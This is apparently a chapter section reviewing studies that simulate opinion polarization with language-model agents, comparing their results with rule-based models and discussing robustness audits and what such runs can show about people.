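In the models described so far, a modeler writes the rule by which an agent's opinion changes. Some modelers now replace that rule with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. The simulation sends it a prompt containing an agent's current opinion and messages from other agents, often with a short description of the person to imitate. The language model returns a new opinion and reasons written in ordinary sentences, which the simulation passes on to other agents. Usually the same language model generates every agent's responses.

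With language-model agents, no equation makes them more extreme when they agree, so if they do become more extreme, the modeler has discovered this instead of assuming it. But the language model also has tendencies from its training that nobody chose for the simulation, such as a preference for accurate statements or for one political side. The prompt can also contain a hidden rule, such as an instruction to persuade their partners, which will make agents give one-sided reasons whatever the language model's tendencies are.

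### Consensus, unless the prompt adds a bias

Researchers can infer the missing rule by fitting equations to the agents' opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that most of the language models it tested closely followed an averaging rule in which agents also stay attached to their starting opinions, with Mistral Large fitting worst. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that this rule holds only for some families of language models. In others, agents behaved as if pulled toward a position other than their starting one, and the group's opinions could move outside their starting range. In a rule-based model, such movement rules out averaging and suggests that agents exchange arguments or evidence, but with language-model agents it may only reflect a tendency of the language model.

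In an early study by Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues (2024), networks of agents reached a consensus that matched the scientific facts, and fragmented only when the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias, as Fadel, Fahs and colleagues recount in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026). The agents' bias toward accurate information prevailed whatever person they were imitating, according to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026). The prompt for confirmation bias imposes biased processing in words, as a rule-based model does with an equation, so the resulting split is little evidence of whether partner choice alone would divide the agents.

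### A thousand agents that choose their contacts

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) obtained two camps without such a prompt. They ran 1,000 agents on each of three issues: party preference, gun control and an abortion ban. Opinions had five levels from left to right, and 40 percent of agents started neutral. In each round, an agent wrote reasons for its opinion, chose to contact either an acquaintance or a random stranger, and tried to persuade that agent. Agents then updated their opinions based on the messages they received. They could also drop contacts, and were not instructed to prefer similar ones.

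The neutral share fell to 22.5 percent on party preference, 5.1 percent on abortion and 0.4 percent on gun control. At first the left-leaning camp was much larger than the right-leaning one. When the team paired agents who held the same opinion, some right-leaning agents switched sides after one conversation, but no left-leaning agents did. The team then told agents to check their messages and opinions for consistency and rewrite them if necessary. With this change, the two camps were about equal in size.

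The share of conversations within a camp rose by 157 to 383 percent during the runs. Part of this rise would occur even if agents chose partners at random. If 30 percent of agents start on each side, random choice puts 18 percent of conversations within a camp. Once the neutral agents have joined two equal camps, that share is 50 percent, an increase of 178 percent. The low rate of contact between opponents is better evidence of homophily. Such contact made up only 7 to 10 percent of conversations, while random choice would give 18 percent at the start and more as the camps grew.

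The evidence that agreement made agents more extreme is weaker. Agents did become more extreme after hearing from more extreme members of their own camp, but averaging opinions would have the same effect. A clear test needs partners with identical opinions, like the pairs described above. Piao and colleagues used those pairs to detect errors, however, and counted any change of opinion as an inconsistency, even the shift from moderate to extreme that the loop predicts when partners agree.

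The team also tried to reduce polarization once the camps had formed. Telling agents to be open-minded lowered the score by 11.8 percent over five rounds, more than making them interact at random did. The score measures agents' average distance from neutral, so the drop shows that they became more moderate, but not that the camps moved closer to merging.

*Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the final version, which covers five language models and no longer has "human-like" in its title. It relates the results to models in which agents accumulate arguments from like-minded partners. The results do resemble those models, but the prompt already ensures that agents give reasons only for their own side.

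### Similar, random and opposing exposure

Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, instead placed agents on fixed networks and had a recommender choose which neighbors each agent heard. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt this simulation with the language model GPT-4o-mini and ran each setting five times. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the variance of beliefs rose by 0.59, compared with 0.58 in the original. On a random network it rose by 0.46, about half the original 0.94.

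The team then changed whom agents heard on the first of these networks. The starting variance, 2.13, follows from the reported results.

| Neighbors that agents heard | Final variance of beliefs | Change from the start | Final correlation with neighbors' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2.72 | +0.59 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.43 | +0.30 | 0.45 |
| Opposing | 1.80 | -0.34 | 0.41 |

Polarization increased when agents heard from similar neighbors, as expected from the loop, but half of the increase remained when they heard from neighbors at random. Something besides selective exposure was therefore also driving beliefs apart, perhaps a tendency of the language model or the way the prompt presented beliefs. In the two main rule-based models, by contrast, choosing partners at random removes any lasting split.

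The correlation between neighbors' beliefs, a common measure of echo chambers, was no lower when agents heard random or opposing neighbors than when they heard like-minded ones. Agents can come to resemble whichever neighbors they listen to, so the correlation can rise on a fixed network without selective exposure.

Sarangi and colleagues also let agents post, reply and share messages as on Twitter, and two camps still emerged. Part of the polarization depended on memory, as the final variance was 2.99 when agents could see their own past decisions and 2.70 when they could not. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the small model Qwen3.5-4B had a greater effect on echo chambers. The correlation with neighbors fell from 0.41 to -0.11, although variance still reached 2.61.

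### A robustness audit

A robustness audit repeats a simulation with different design choices to see which conclusions still hold. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited a simulated social network of 100 agents who discussed the regulation of AI for 15 rounds. They ran each setting 30 times with the language model GPT-5.2. The table shows assortativity and the share of interactions between agents on the same side. Assortativity is 0 when interactions are unrelated to opinion and 1 when agents interact only with others who share their opinion.

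| What the team varied | Assortativity | Same-side interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily of the starting network (low, medium, high) | 0.14, 0.25, 0.29 | 46%, 54%, 54% |
| Which side held the best-connected positions | No significant change | 69 to 76% |
| Posts in each feed (5 or 10) | 0.25, 0.28 | 54%, 57% |
| Length of memory | No significant change | No significant change |
| How often agents were active | No significant change | No significant change |

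The conclusion that agents interact mostly with their own side held under every change except low homophily. Ye and colleagues do not consider this exception a flaw, since homophily should affect echo chambers, but it does limit the conclusion to networks that are already somewhat sorted. The two null results are less informative, because 30 runs can be too few to detect a small effect.

Agents in this audit could not change their opinions, so the audit tested who interacts with whom, not whether interaction makes anyone more extreme. Their fixed opinions may also explain why memory made no difference here but did in the simulation by Sarangi and colleagues, where remembering past decisions could keep an agent's opinion from changing.

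Wording can matter more than any of these settings. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and described the same strategic player either in plain prose or in a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The main audit of the social network did not vary the description format, so a similar effect on polarization remains possible.

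### Mixed populations and uniform groups

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, put rule-based and language-model agents into one population of 50. The agents started with opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control or abortion. Rule-based agents averaged their contacts' opinions with their own starting opinion, while the others used Phi-4. After each step, every agent connected to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own starting opinion. The team varied the share of rule-based agents from none to all over 540 runs.

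Populations of language-model agents were less polarized than populations of rule-based agents, with an opinion variance of 0.30 compared with 0.60, and formed less distinct communities. The difference is partly built into the rule-based model, whose equation keeps pulling agents back to their starting opinions. The language-model agents moved further from theirs. The results might have differed if the rule-based agents had exchanged signals.

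Jiang and colleagues attribute the camps to the rule for choosing contacts, because three types of starting network gave similar results. But every run used that rule, which replaced all the starting ties after one step. A run with random contacts would show how much of the division was already present in the Reddit opinions.

Fadel and colleagues studied groups that became uniform. Each group had 25 agents, with 12 on each side of an issue and one neutral. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction for ten rounds on fixed networks. The team used three small language models and paired each of the 108 group runs with a solo run, in which the same agents reread only their own earlier answers.

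Solo agents lost 44 percent of their variance in opinion on average, so the language models drifted toward uniformity without any social influence. Groups lost even more in 98 of the 108 comparisons. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side ended on the same side, and in 21 of these they all held the same extreme position. Averaging cannot explain these one-sided outcomes, because the starting opinions averaged about zero. Two large and firm opposing camps remained in only 2 runs, although 13 of the 25 agents had a confirmation-bias prompt.

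These groups resemble Baumann and colleagues' rule-based model without homophily, in which influence moves the whole population to one side. Fadel and colleagues' networks were fixed and unrelated to opinion, whereas Piao and colleagues' agents chose their contacts and formed two camps. This difference is consistent with the loop between partner choice and influence, but the studies also differ in prompts, language models and group size. Flint et al. (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify, create or reverse a language model's biases, and that these effects change nonlinearly with the number of agents. An experiment that varied only how contacts were chosen would give stronger evidence than comparing the two studies.

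### What such runs can show about people

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found two familiar patterns, homophily and social influence, in networks of language-model agents. But a language model's training text includes human arguments and probably also research on polarization. If the agents split into two camps, they may be reproducing accounts of polarization that the model learned from that text. Running the same model more times measures its behavior more precisely, but does not replace a sample of people.

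*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between how individuals changed their beliefs after seeing others' opinions and how language models changed theirs in the same situation. A simulation could still match a population's overall distribution if individual errors canceled out, but it would be a poor guide to who becomes more extreme and why.

For now, these simulations are best treated as another kind of model. Researchers can use them to show that a mechanism is possible when agents communicate in ordinary language, and to come up with experiments. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) presents its findings as hypotheses to test with human participants. Ye and colleagues would require stronger audits for claims about mechanisms than for such exploratory work, and the strongest audits for policy advice.

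To support a claim about the loop, a modeler would first need to show that the result holds when the prompts are reworded and when the language model is changed. Running each agent alone would measure how much its beliefs drift without influence from others. Switching off one link in the loop at a time, as in rule-based models, would show whether the loop caused the split.

Even a simulation that passed all these checks would describe only language models. To provide evidence about people, it would have to make predictions that human data could contradict. A modeler could simulate a new version of the Groningen experiment, with an invented issue and unpublished arguments, before running it with people. The simulation would have to predict how much each kind of meeting changes the gap between the sides. If participants could also choose their partners, the experiment would test whether the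 agents avoid opponents as much as people do.
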